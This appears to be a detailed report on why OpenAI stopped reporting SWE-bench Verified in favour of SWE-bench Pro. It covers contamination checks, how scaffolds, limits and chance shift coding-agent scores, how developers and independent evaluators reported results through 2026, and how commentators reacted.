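Scores on Pro also had more room to rise. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in December 2025, had reached 56.4%, which left about 319 public tasks unsolved. The leading model on Verified had about 95 left. But the unsolved tasks are useful for measuring progress only if they can be solved, and OpenAI's announcement reports no audit of Pro like the one the company had just done on Verified.

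OpenAI ran its contamination probe on Pro and reported some cases of contamination, but said they were "significantly rarer and less egregious" than on Verified. No model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. Watkins called the evidence very light and said a couple of models might be slightly familiar with one or two of the repositories.

This is a good sign, but Pro would probably have looked cleaner than Verified even if models had seen both sets of repositories equally often. Pro's gold patches are much longer. GPT-5.2 had to recall only two added lines for the Django login task, and reciting a hundred lines spread over four files is far harder. OpenAI had also counted recall of the original task description as a sign of exposure on Verified, but people rewrote Pro's descriptions for the benchmark, so a model could not have learned the new wording from a project's old bug reports.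 Still, the probe covered partial recall, so widespread memorisation of Pro would probably have shown up. The result applies only to models of that period, since later ones could have trained on Pro's public tasks and solutions.

OpenAI wrote that Pro was "not perfect" and recommended it only until new, uncontaminated tests were ready. It was building some of these tests itself and asked other researchers to do the same. Glaese expected that Pro, too, would eventually stop being the right benchmark.

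The temporary status fits OpenAI's conclusion from Verified that any test built from public material risks contamination, since Pro's public split is also built from public material. OpenAI preferred the approach it used for GDPval, its test of professional office work, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. That takes much more time and money than running unit tests.

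### OpenAI's own scores on Pro

OpenAI was already emphasizing Pro some months before its February announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, opened its coding section with the model's score of 55.6% on Pro, which it called a new state of the art. It also said that Pro covers four languages and aims to resist contamination, two of the later reasons for preferring it. OpenAI had not yet dropped Verified, and the launch figures reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* include a score of 80.0% on that test. They also include a Verified score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but none for it on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex followed on 18 December with 56.4% on Pro, which OpenAI again called the best score so far, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context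 understanding* (2025).

Latent Space called the recommendation charitable because OpenAI was endorsing a test on which its models were far from the top and behind even Gemini 3. Scale AI's own runs partly support this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 43.3%, GPT-5 41.8% and GPT-5.2 29.9%. The margins of error for the first three are about 3.5 points either way, so GPT-5 was not clearly behind the other two, but GPT-5.2 was. OpenAI's and Scale AI's scores for GPT-5.2 differ by more than 25 points, mostly because the companies ran the test differently, so how generous the recommendation looks depends on whose scores one uses.

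### Scale AI's response

Scale AI welcomed the decision. Bing Liu, its head of research and a co-author of the Pro paper, agreed with OpenAI's criticisms of Verified and said they were "core motivations" for building Pro. *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026) summarises his concerns as ambiguous tasks, contamination and the limits of grading with narrow unit tests. Liu called Pro "one step" towards more realistic and reliable evaluation.

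Of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, Pro addresses grading the least. It still uses the tests that each project's developers wrote for their own solution, though it removes some and adds notes telling the model about details the tests check. Deng and colleagues list this as a limitation of the benchmark, because the tests can still reject a correct solution that the developers did not anticipate.

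## Why does one model have several SWE-bench Pro scores?

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex has two scores on the same 731 public tasks. OpenAI reported 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE, while Scale AI's public leaderboard lists 41.0%. The first is a developer-reported score, which a model's maker publishes using its own scaffold and settings. The second is a standardised score, which an outside body obtains by running every model in a common scaffold. A Pro score depends on the scaffold, how long the model may work, which split of the test it attempts and, to a smaller extent, chance. Two published scores often differ in several of these at once.

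### Limits on steps and cost

GPT-5's first published score, 23.3%, came from runs that stopped early. An agent works in turns, issuing a command and reading the result in each one. The first version of the SWE-bench Pro paper gave the limit as 200 turns. In October 2025, Deng and colleagues explained in the test's code repository that the runs had stopped at 50 turns or $2 in costs, and that this had held performance down. They then reran several models with up to 250 turns and no cost limit.

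GPT-5 now has four scores from Scale AI on the public tasks, all in the SWE-agent scaffold:

| Reasoning effort | Limits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 turns, $2 | 23.3% |
| High | 50 turns, $2 | 25.9% |
| High | 250 turns, no cost limit (interim result, 2025) | 36.3% |
| High | 250 turns, no cost limit (current leaderboard) | 41.8% |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Raising it added only 2.6 points, so most of the increase came after Scale AI lifted the limits. The last two rows differ by 5.5 points despite having the same stated limits. Deng and colleagues had described the interim figures as initial runs that might change.

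Claude Sonnet 4 is a cleaner example, because Scale AI does not list separate effort settings for it. Its score rose from 17.6% with the limits to 42.7% without them, which means it solved about 180 more tasks. GPT-5 scored higher than Sonnet 4 in the capped runs but lower in the interim uncapped runs.

In the capped runs, GPT-5 at high effort failed 541 tasks and submitted no patch for 394 of them. Deng and colleagues used another copy of GPT-5 to classify each failure from the last 20 turns of the run, and it attributed nearly all of the 394 to poor tool use. But GPT-5 solved many more tasks when it was allowed more turns and a larger budget, so many of these runs had probably just been cut off by the caps.

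### The drop "from 80% to 23%"

No model fell from 80% on Verified to 23% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, though people often summarize the results that way. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23% on Pro in the capped runs of September 2025, and Scale AI's own comparison lists them at just over 70% on Verified. The models that scored 80% on Verified came out in the following months. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists developer-reported Verified scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2.

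Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on Pro on Scale AI's leaderboard, or about 52% according to Anthropic. Those scores are roughly 29 to 35 points below its Verified score, so Pro is still a much harder test, but the gap is far smaller than 57 points.

The old score stayed in circulation partly because Scale AI kept publishing it. Its leaderboard still showed GPT-5 at 23.3% in November 2025, a month after Scale AI had posted the interim uncapped results. The introduction to the current leaderboard gives around 23% as the score for top models, while the leader in the table below it has 61.5%.

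The capped score also distorts claims about progress. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI wrote that models had improved on the public tasks from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No model on Scale AI's leaderboard comes near 80%, so the later figure must come from a different set-up. Replacing the capped 23.3% with GPT-5's uncapped 41.8% would remove about a third of the gain, even without adjusting for the change of scaffold.

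### Scaffolds

GPT-5.2-Codex's two scores differ by 15.4 points, or 112 tasks. OpenAI builds its Codex models for its own coding agent, also called Codex. In the launch post, OpenAI lists "native compaction" among the model's improvements, which lets it condense the record of a long job and keep working. A general scaffold such as SWE-agent may not let the model use this feature. The scaffold is most likely the main cause of the difference, but the two companies may also have chosen different effort settings or limits.

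Scale AI has isolated the effect better on a different test, *SWE Atlas*, which consists of questions about large codebases. It lists some models twice, once for each scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal command-line-only scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30% in mini-swe-agent. Both models scored three to five points higher in their developer's own product. GPT-5.4 ranks joint second in either scaffold, while Opus 4.6 ranks joint second in Claude Code and joint seventh in mini-swe-agent.

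A developer's score can be higher or lower than Scale AI's for the same model, so no fixed adjustment converts one into the other. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported 57.7% on Pro's public tasks, and Scale AI measured 59.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported 54.2%, according to AI Stats, a site that collects such scores, and Scale AI measured 46.1%.

Conditions on Scale AI's leaderboard also differ between models. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, ran in mini-swe-agent, and the older ones ran in SWE-agent. Deng and colleagues found that the two scaffolds gave comparable results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they compared them on only that model. The leaderboard also greys out rows from runs with the old 50-turn limit. On *SWE Atlas*, Scale Labs raised the limit for newer models from 250 steps to 500 in July 2026.

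### How much is chance?

Suppose a model solves 60% of the 731 public tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of all the similar tasks that Scale AI could have chosen, the standard error of the score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 731) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which comes to about ±3.6 points, or 26 tasks. The model's pass rate on the wider pool could plausibly be anywhere from 56.4% to 63.6%.

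A gap between two models has error from both scores. If each had attempted its own random sample, two models near 60% would need to be about 5 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. Several published gaps are much smaller:

- OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.4 gives it 57.7%, GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8% and GPT-5.2 55.6%.
- GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI called state of the art, beat GPT-5.2 by 0.8 points, or about six tasks.
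- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale AI's public leaderboard with 61.5%, only 2.4 points ahead of GPT-5.4.
- The models in seventh to eleventh place on that leaderboard are all within 2.6 points of each other.

The five-point rule is a little too strict because the models attempt the same tasks, so the significance of a gap depends on how often one model solves a task that the other fails. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.2 by about 15 tasks. That lead would be statistically significant if their results differed on no more than about 60 tasks, but it would mean little if they differed on 150. A table of total scores doesn't show how many tasks they differed on.

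The formula understates the uncertainty by treating the 731 tasks as independent, when they come from only 11 projects. Deng and colleagues found that every model solved under 10% of the tasks in some projects, while some models solved over half in others. Scores could move by more than 3.6 points with a different set of 11 projects.

Some of the margins on Scale AI's leaderboard also look wrong. The ±2.15 beside GPT-5.2's 29.9% should be about ±3.3, and the same ±2.15 appears beside three much weaker models. GPT-5's ±3.49 fits its interim score of 36.3% rather than the 41.8% now listed, so Scale AI may have updated the score without updating the margin.

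Scores from smaller subsets are less precise. Morph describes an experiment in which the Belgian research institute imec ran two open models on 64 Pro tasks using three scaffolds, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The six combinations solved between 28 and 33 tasks. With 64 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the scaffolds. However, one of the models needed about twice as much computing time in Claude Code as in Codex, even though the scores hardly differed.

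### Public and commercial tasks

Scale AI keeps a separate leaderboard for the 276 commercial tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the commercial ones. The margin on the commercial score is wider, about 5 points, but chance can't explain a gap of 22.5. (Opus 4.5 is therefore a model that went from about 80% on Verified to 23% on Pro, though on a split that the usual claim does not refer to.)

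Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard from September 2026 allows the same comparison for other models:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 18.0% | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 41.0% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

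In the first, capped runs at medium effort, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, a drop of 8.4 points. Its newer public score of 41.8% comes from later runs at high effort, so comparing it with the old commercial score makes the drop look larger than any of those above. Sonnet 4 has the same problem, with an old commercial score of 9.1% and a new public score of 42.7%.

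A real drop like Opus 4.5's could come from contamination, which helps only on the public tasks, or from the commercial tasks being harder. Difficulty varies enough between the public projects that the 18 commercial codebases could easily be harder on average, which would lower scores even without memorisation.

The two Claude models' results are evidence against contamination as the main cause. Opus 4.6 is newer and had at least as much opportunity to learn the public code, yet it scored only 4.8 points lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones. Given the margins of error on both scores, that drop may not be real. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 6 points on the public tasks and by almost 24 on the commercial ones.

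Difficulty alone doesn't explain the scores very well either, because GPT-5.2-Codex scored below Opus 4.5 on the public tasks and above it on the commercial ones. Scaffolds could account for some of the apparent difference between splits. Opus 4.6 ran in mini-swe-agent on both leaderboards, but Opus 4.5 ran in the older scaffold, which may have worked poorly on the start-ups' code.

Scale AI could learn more by running Opus 4.5 on the commercial tasks in mini-swe-agent, or by having engineers attempt a sample from both splits. If the engineers also solved half as many of the commercial tasks, difficulty alone could explain the drop. For a company choosing a model to work on its private code, the cause matters less, and the commercial score is probably the better guide.

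### How the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, publishes a dashboard of AI capabilities and switched its coding measure from Verified to Pro in 2026. It wanted to test every model in the same scaffold, and chose Terminus-2, which gives a model a command line and no special tools. But if a model scored below the score its developer reported, CAIS would not know whether the cause was the scaffold or a fault in its own installation.

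CAIS first tried to reproduce OpenAI's result in Codex, OpenAI's own agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, scored 54.7% in Codex, against the 57.7% that OpenAI had published. On the same machines, it scored 50.5% in Terminus-2, 7.2 points below OpenAI's figure. Changing the scaffold from Codex to Terminus-2 accounts for 4.2 of those points, and the other 3 come from everything else that differed between OpenAI's run and CAIS's.

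The three-point difference could be chance, but CAIS also scored the two smaller versions of the model lower than OpenAI did, by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.3 for GPT-5.4 nano. Its conditions may therefore have been slightly tougher. CAIS gave each task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes. It also removed the repository's later history and blocked GitHub so that a model couldn't look up the fix. CAIS does not say which of these conditions, if any, lowered the scores.

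The smaller models depended far more on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.7% in Codex but 38.3% in Terminus-2, and nano scored 52.1% and 37.4%. CAIS puts the gap for the original GPT-5 at 25 points.

Claude models did not suffer in the same way. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost exactly Anthropic's own figure of 51.6%, and Opus 4.6 scored above Anthropic's figure. This reverses the order of the two leading models of early 2026:

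| Source of the score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 |
| Scale AI, mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4 by 7.2 |
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 |

Chance could easily explain a gap of five points, but both standardised gaps are larger, and they point in opposite directions. Both scaffolds are simple and run on the command line, but Scale AI limited the number of turns while CAIS limited the time, and the scaffolds give models different instructions. The published scores don't show how much each difference affected the results. A common scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but the one an evaluator picks may suit one company's models better. A developer's score at least shows what the model can do in the product that customers will use.

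### What a score has to state

Two Pro scores are comparable if both runs used the same split and version of the test, the same scaffold, and the same limits on turns, time and cost. Reports should also give the model's effort setting along with its name, as GPT-5's four scores show.

The version matters because Scale AI has changed the benchmark. In February 2026 it removed some hidden tests, including ones that passed only if the year was 2025. A model tested in January 2026 could have failed a task with one of those tests even if its solution was correct. In September 2026 Scale AI also released a second version of the public split, with 642 tasks instead of 731, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

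An evaluator should also report what information the model had. When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and interface notes from GPT-5 running at high effort, its score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Access to the internet or to the project's later history can raise a score.

The grading can also differ. According to a July 2026 report cited by Morph, one way of running Scale AI's grader locally timed out after 60 seconds and counted the task as failed. These timeouts were common for Go and JavaScript projects with long test suites.

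Finally, a score should be reported with its number of attempts. AI Stats describes Anthropic's 52% for Opus 4.5 as an average of five runs and Google's 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a single attempt. Averaging reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky runs without favouring a model. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.4 labels the row "SWE-Bench Pro (Public)", which specifies the split but gives no other details of the test.

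## Did other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro in their launches?

By June 2026 most leading developers had SWE-bench Pro scores for their newest models, but far fewer had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores, while Anthropic published both, and several Chinese developers seem to have done the same. Some of the move to Pro came before OpenAI recommended it on 23 February, so the recommendation explains only part of the move.

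OpenAI had asked developers to stop reporting Verified and to start reporting the public split of Pro. A developer could easily do one without the other.

### Launches before the recommendation

Anthropic published a Pro score for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI gave the test the most prominent place in its GPT-5.2 launch. The model scored 52.0% without extended thinking and 51.6% with it. Anthropic did not emphasize the result. The system card's summary table listed Verified but not Pro, and the Pro score appeared in a later section. That section described Pro as a set of 1,865 problems but did not name the split Anthropic had used.

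OpenAI was already moving toward Pro. In its December post on GPT-5.2, it placed Pro above Verified in the main table and included a chart for Pro but not for Verified.

On 5 February 2026 the two companies released new models and made opposite choices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported 56.8% on Pro and no Verified score, 18 days before the company explained what was wrong with Verified. In December OpenAI had written that Pro "aims to be" more resistant to contamination, but in February it wrote more confidently that Pro "is" more resistant.

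For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 80.8% on Verified and 77.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The SWE-bench section of the system card no longer included Pro and did not explain why. The card still described Verified as 500 problems that human engineers had confirmed to be solvable, a description that OpenAI's audit soon contradicted.

Anthropic may have left Pro out because Opus 4.6 compared poorly. The Pro score it published for the model in April was 53.4%, below GPT-5.3-Codex's. But the February card includes several other tests on which Opus 4.6 trailed a competitor. For one of them, Anthropic put the lower of two scores in its summary table, saying it wanted to avoid cherry-picking.

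Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, four days before OpenAI's announcement. It scored 80.6% on Verified and 54.2% on Pro. All three companies had therefore used Pro before OpenAI asked developers to use it.

### Scores from November 2025 to June 2026

The table below covers the main models from these three companies. The figures for OpenAI's models and for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from the developers' posts and system cards. An online summary of Anthropic's system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives both scores for that model. The Pro score for Opus 4.7 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The Verified scores for Opus 4.7 and Gemini come from Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*.

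The scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Morph, which copies them from a site that collects developers' claims. Morph's figures match the developers' own documents for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The dates for the two newest models are those on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Epoch AI lists several of the other release dates.

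| Model | Date | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Not reported | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 80.8% | Not in system card (53.4% published in April) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| *OpenAI's recommendation* | *23 February* | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | Not reported | 57.7% |
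| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 87.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Not reported | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 95.0% | 80.0% |

The developers say little about how they got these scores. OpenAI doesn't name the scaffold behind its Pro score in any of its four launch posts, though the choice of scaffold can change a score by 15 points or more. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the effort setting and warns that OpenAI's research environment may differ slightly from the product. In its launch notes for Opus 4.7, Anthropic names the scaffold it used for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but not the one it used for SWE-bench.

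### Who dropped Verified?

OpenAI replaced Verified with Pro, and its posts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 contain no Verified score. Anthropic did not drop Verified, and all four of its models in the table that were released after the recommendation have scores on both tests.

CAIS described the trend more strongly, writing that developers were "shifting from SWE-Bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro". That description fits OpenAI, but Anthropic added Pro and kept Verified.

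The evidence on Chinese developers is less direct. Morph lists scores on both tests for recent models from four of them:

| Developer and model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7 Max | 80.4% | 60.6% |
| MiniMax, M3 | 80.5% | 59.0% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro-Max | 80.6% | 55.4% |

These developers probably published both numbers, but being listed does not prove that they did. The list's scores are supposedly all developer-reported, and they include 62.1% on Pro for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Morph says an outside party measured that score because Z.ai published no SWE-bench figure at launch. If that is right, GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of a developer reporting a score on neither test. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 is also listed, at 58.4% on Pro.

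Meta's case is also unclear. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 61.5% for Muse Spark 1.1, the same as its score on Scale AI's leaderboard. Meta may have quoted Scale AI's result, or Morph may have copied it from the leaderboard.

No model in the table launched with only a Verified score after 23 February. Opus 4.6 had done so earlier that month.

### Did the recommendation cause the change?

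Anthropic's return to Pro in April is the most likely case of a developer following OpenAI's recommendation. Anthropic left Pro out of its 5 February launch, OpenAI recommended the test on 23 February, and Anthropic then published a Pro score for its next flagship, Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also had its own reason to publish that score, since Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was larger on Pro (24.4 points) than on Verified (13.1 points).

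OpenAI may have influenced other developers more by withholding its Verified scores than by asking them to change. Because OpenAI had not published a Verified score for GPT-5.4, a competitor that wanted a comparison using developer-reported scores could use SWE-bench Pro but not Verified. For example, in coverage of the Opus 4.7 launch, The Decoder led with the Pro result and compared it with GPT-5.4's 57.7%, while Vellum led with the Verified result and named Gemini 3.1 Pro as the competitor.

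OpenAI itself soon gave Pro less prominence. It had included the test in the main table for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but left it out for GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%. Anthropic had reported 64.3% for Opus 4.7 a week before GPT-5.5 came out. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.5's score in the text and put the comparison with Opus 4.7 in the detailed results at the end.

The main table began with two other coding tests instead. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of Opus 4.7 at 69.4%, although Opus 4.7 led on Pro. The second test, Expert-SWE, is internal to OpenAI, which estimates that its tasks would take a person a median of about 20 hours. OpenAI had called for private tests of this kind in February, but competitors have no way to report their own scores on Expert-SWE.

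### What Anthropic said about memorisation and grading

Anthropic published its Pro scores with a warning about memorisation, which OpenAI's early launch posts lacked. Its memorisation analysis for Mythos Preview covered Pro as well as Verified. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7* that its memorisation screens had again flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. It wrote that Opus 4.7's margin over Opus 4.6 "holds" when those problems are excluded.

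The footnote does not give the number of flagged problems or the scores without them, and it compares only two Claude models. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.4 by 6.6 points on Pro, but the footnote does not show how much of that lead would remain if the flagged problems were excluded.

The footnote also does not cover faulty tests, the other half of OpenAI's case against Verified. For SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, Anthropic did remove one task that would not run properly and ten tests that failed at random on its machines. The launch notes for Opus 4.7 mention no such corrections to Pro.

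Anthropic was willing to drop a test if it thought the test's problems were serious enough. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. For Opus 4.6, it had left out the airline part of a customer-service test because the grader expected the model to refuse certain booking changes that Claude had found ways to make within the written rules.

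Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench scores and added a caveat. It had done the same with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, where it suspected that contamination had inflated Claude's results. This approach lets readers compare each Claude model with earlier ones, but people often quote the scores without the caveat.

### How quickly the top score rose

On 23 February, the highest developer-reported score on Pro was 56.8%, which left about 316 of the public tasks unsolved. Mythos Preview reached 77.8% six weeks later. Fable 5 reached 80.0% on 9 June, leaving about 146 tasks unsolved, less than half the February number.

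The rise came almost entirely from Anthropic. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the model's results, estimates that Mythos Preview was roughly three months ahead of the trend on Pro, compared with a month or two on many other good benchmarks. It calls the estimate uncertain and raises memorisation as a possible reason for the larger lead on Pro.

OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro scores rose only from 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December to 58.6% for GPT-5.5 in April, a gain of about 22 tasks. But its Terminal-Bench scores rose from 62.2% to 82.7% over the same period, so its models were clearly improving at some kinds of programming work. Anthropic's higher Pro scores show that the benchmark had no hard limit near 58%, but they don't show why OpenAI's models stayed there.

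### Did Pro separate models better?

At the time of the recommendation, SWE-bench Pro separated GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 only slightly better than Verified did. Their scores were within 0.8 points of each other on Verified and within 2.2 points on Pro. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The order also reversed, with Opus 4.6 first on Verified and last on Pro.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 illustrate the problem with Verified. Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 4.5, although it had improved from 59.8% to 65.4% on Terminal-Bench and from 66.3% to 72.7% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's Verified score to 81.4% by adding a paragraph of instructions to use its tools more, write its own tests first and look for root causes, which was a larger change than the difference between the two models. But Pro would not have helped much,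 since the two models' developer-reported Pro scores differ by only 1.4 points.

Later launches favour Pro more clearly. The next table gives the gap between pairs of models and, in brackets, that gap divided by its standard error. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

| Models compared | Gap on Verified | Gap on Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 6.8 points (3.0) | 10.9 points (4.3) |
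| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 1.0 point (0.5) | 4.9 points (2.0) |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 6.4 points (3.7) | 10.8 points (4.8) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-Max and Qwen3.7 Max | 0.2 points (0.1) | 5.2 points (2.0) |

Verified could still detect a large improvement, such as the one from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but it could not distinguish Opus 4.7 from Opus 4.8. It also could not distinguish between the four Chinese models in the earlier table, whose Verified scores are within two tasks of each other. On Pro, the highest and lowest scores among those four are about 38 tasks apart.

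A wider spread of scores is useful only if it comes from differences between the models. That is a reasonable assumption for two Claude models, which Anthropic probably ran in similar ways. It is much less safe for models from different companies, because each company used its own scaffold, and CAIS had found that changing the scaffold could reverse the order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Developers' set-ups may also be part of the reason scores on Verified were so close. In Epoch AI's own runs on Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76%, while the developers' figures put them 0.2 points apart.

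## How did leaderboards, independent evaluators and practitioners respond?

Organisations that run coding tests themselves were divided on whether to follow OpenAI. CAIS moved its dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, while Epoch AI and the SWE-bench team kept Verified running. Most commentators accepted at least part of OpenAI's criticism of Verified but disagreed about what should follow from it. METR's March 2026 study of project maintainers found that code can pass the hidden tests and still be unacceptable to the project, a problem that new tasks alone would not fix.

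### Leaderboards

CAIS said it moved to Pro because leading models were nearing the ceiling on older tests and Pro would give a clearer signal. It did not mention contamination or faulty tests, so it seems to have wanted Pro mainly because leading models had more room to improve on it.

On 12 February, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI released a major upgrade of its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified and retested important models, whose scores rose significantly. It was still adjusting the software on 6 March. Its page for the benchmark carries the label "Flawed" but gives no date or reason for it. Epoch AI had called the error rate "relatively low" in June 2025 and has not raised its estimate since, so the label is probably based on something other than its own count of bad tasks, perhaps OpenAI's audit.

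The SWE-bench team had also just updated its leaderboard. On 19 February, Willison (2026) welcomed the new results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the model developers had not produced them. Willison said that giving every model the same instructions was important for a fair comparison, but noted that the results therefore don't measure the quality of each company's own scaffold.

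| Model | Developer's score | SWE-bench team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% |

In the common scaffold, the gap between the first and last of these models grew from 0.9 to 4 percentage points, or 20 tasks, which could still be due to chance on a test of 500. The SWE-bench team kept the Verified leaderboard after OpenAI's decision and continued to build other tests. In May, it released ProgramBench, which requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

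Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, had abandoned SWE-bench long before February, according to Latent Space. By late November its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* included neither Verified nor Pro.

Vals AI kept running SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's newer models after OpenAI stopped publishing its own scores.

### How commentators read the decision

Latent Space had joked for months about model launches that raised the Verified record by a fraction of a point. It called OpenAI's decision to move away from Verified authoritative, and said only OpenAI could have made it because the company had helped create the benchmark. Latent Space considered contamination the most damning finding, although OpenAI had stronger evidence that some tests were faulty.

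Several readers overstated the findings. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that figure was the share of audited tasks only. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that Anthropic's models could recite the entire set of solutions word for word. OpenAI had published one example from a Claude model, in which the model recalled the old code rather than the fix.

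The Decoder also raised a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, especially open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI did have something to gain, because in the SWE-bench team's February run the open Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 scored 75.8%, three points above GPT-5.2, and GLM-5, another open Chinese model, tied with GPT-5.2.

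Moving to Pro did little to restore OpenAI's lead, however. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 later matched GPT-5.5's developer-reported score on Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max beat it by two points. Pro was therefore a poor choice for a company trying to hold off Chinese competitors, but OpenAI could not have known those scores in February, so they don't settle its motive for the move.

Yu Su, an associate professor at Ohio State University, saw the change as normal. Sawers quotes him as saying that every benchmark has a "shelf life", which reflects the field's progress. He thinks tests have to keep up with the abilities researchers care about, and that replacing them is a good sign. Mia Glaese of OpenAI described a similar cycle on the Latent Space podcast. She said a test becomes popular when models solve perhaps 20% of it and developers have something to work towards, but another 0.1 points means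 little once scores are very high.

This account explains saturation well and contamination partly, since more text about a public benchmark accumulates every year, but it doesn't explain the faulty tests. The test that requires a function named `get_annotation` was just as unfair in August 2024, but GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the tasks then, so a few dozen unfair ones were easy to miss. A new benchmark can also have unfair tests when it is released. One critic accused Pro of this in a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's announcement.

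In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter compared the episode to SPEC, a long-running series of processor speed tests that have repeatedly been retired and replaced. Another replied that a speed test can't saturate in the same way, because a faster processor is always conceivable, while a pass/fail test stops at 100%. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, recommended two of his team's tests that have no fixed maximum. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up a program, and CodeClash has models compete against one another. Developers can still tune for a test that has no maximum, however. A third commenter recalled that compiler makers had added optimisations that sped up particular SPEC programs and probably nothing else.

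### The case for keeping public tests

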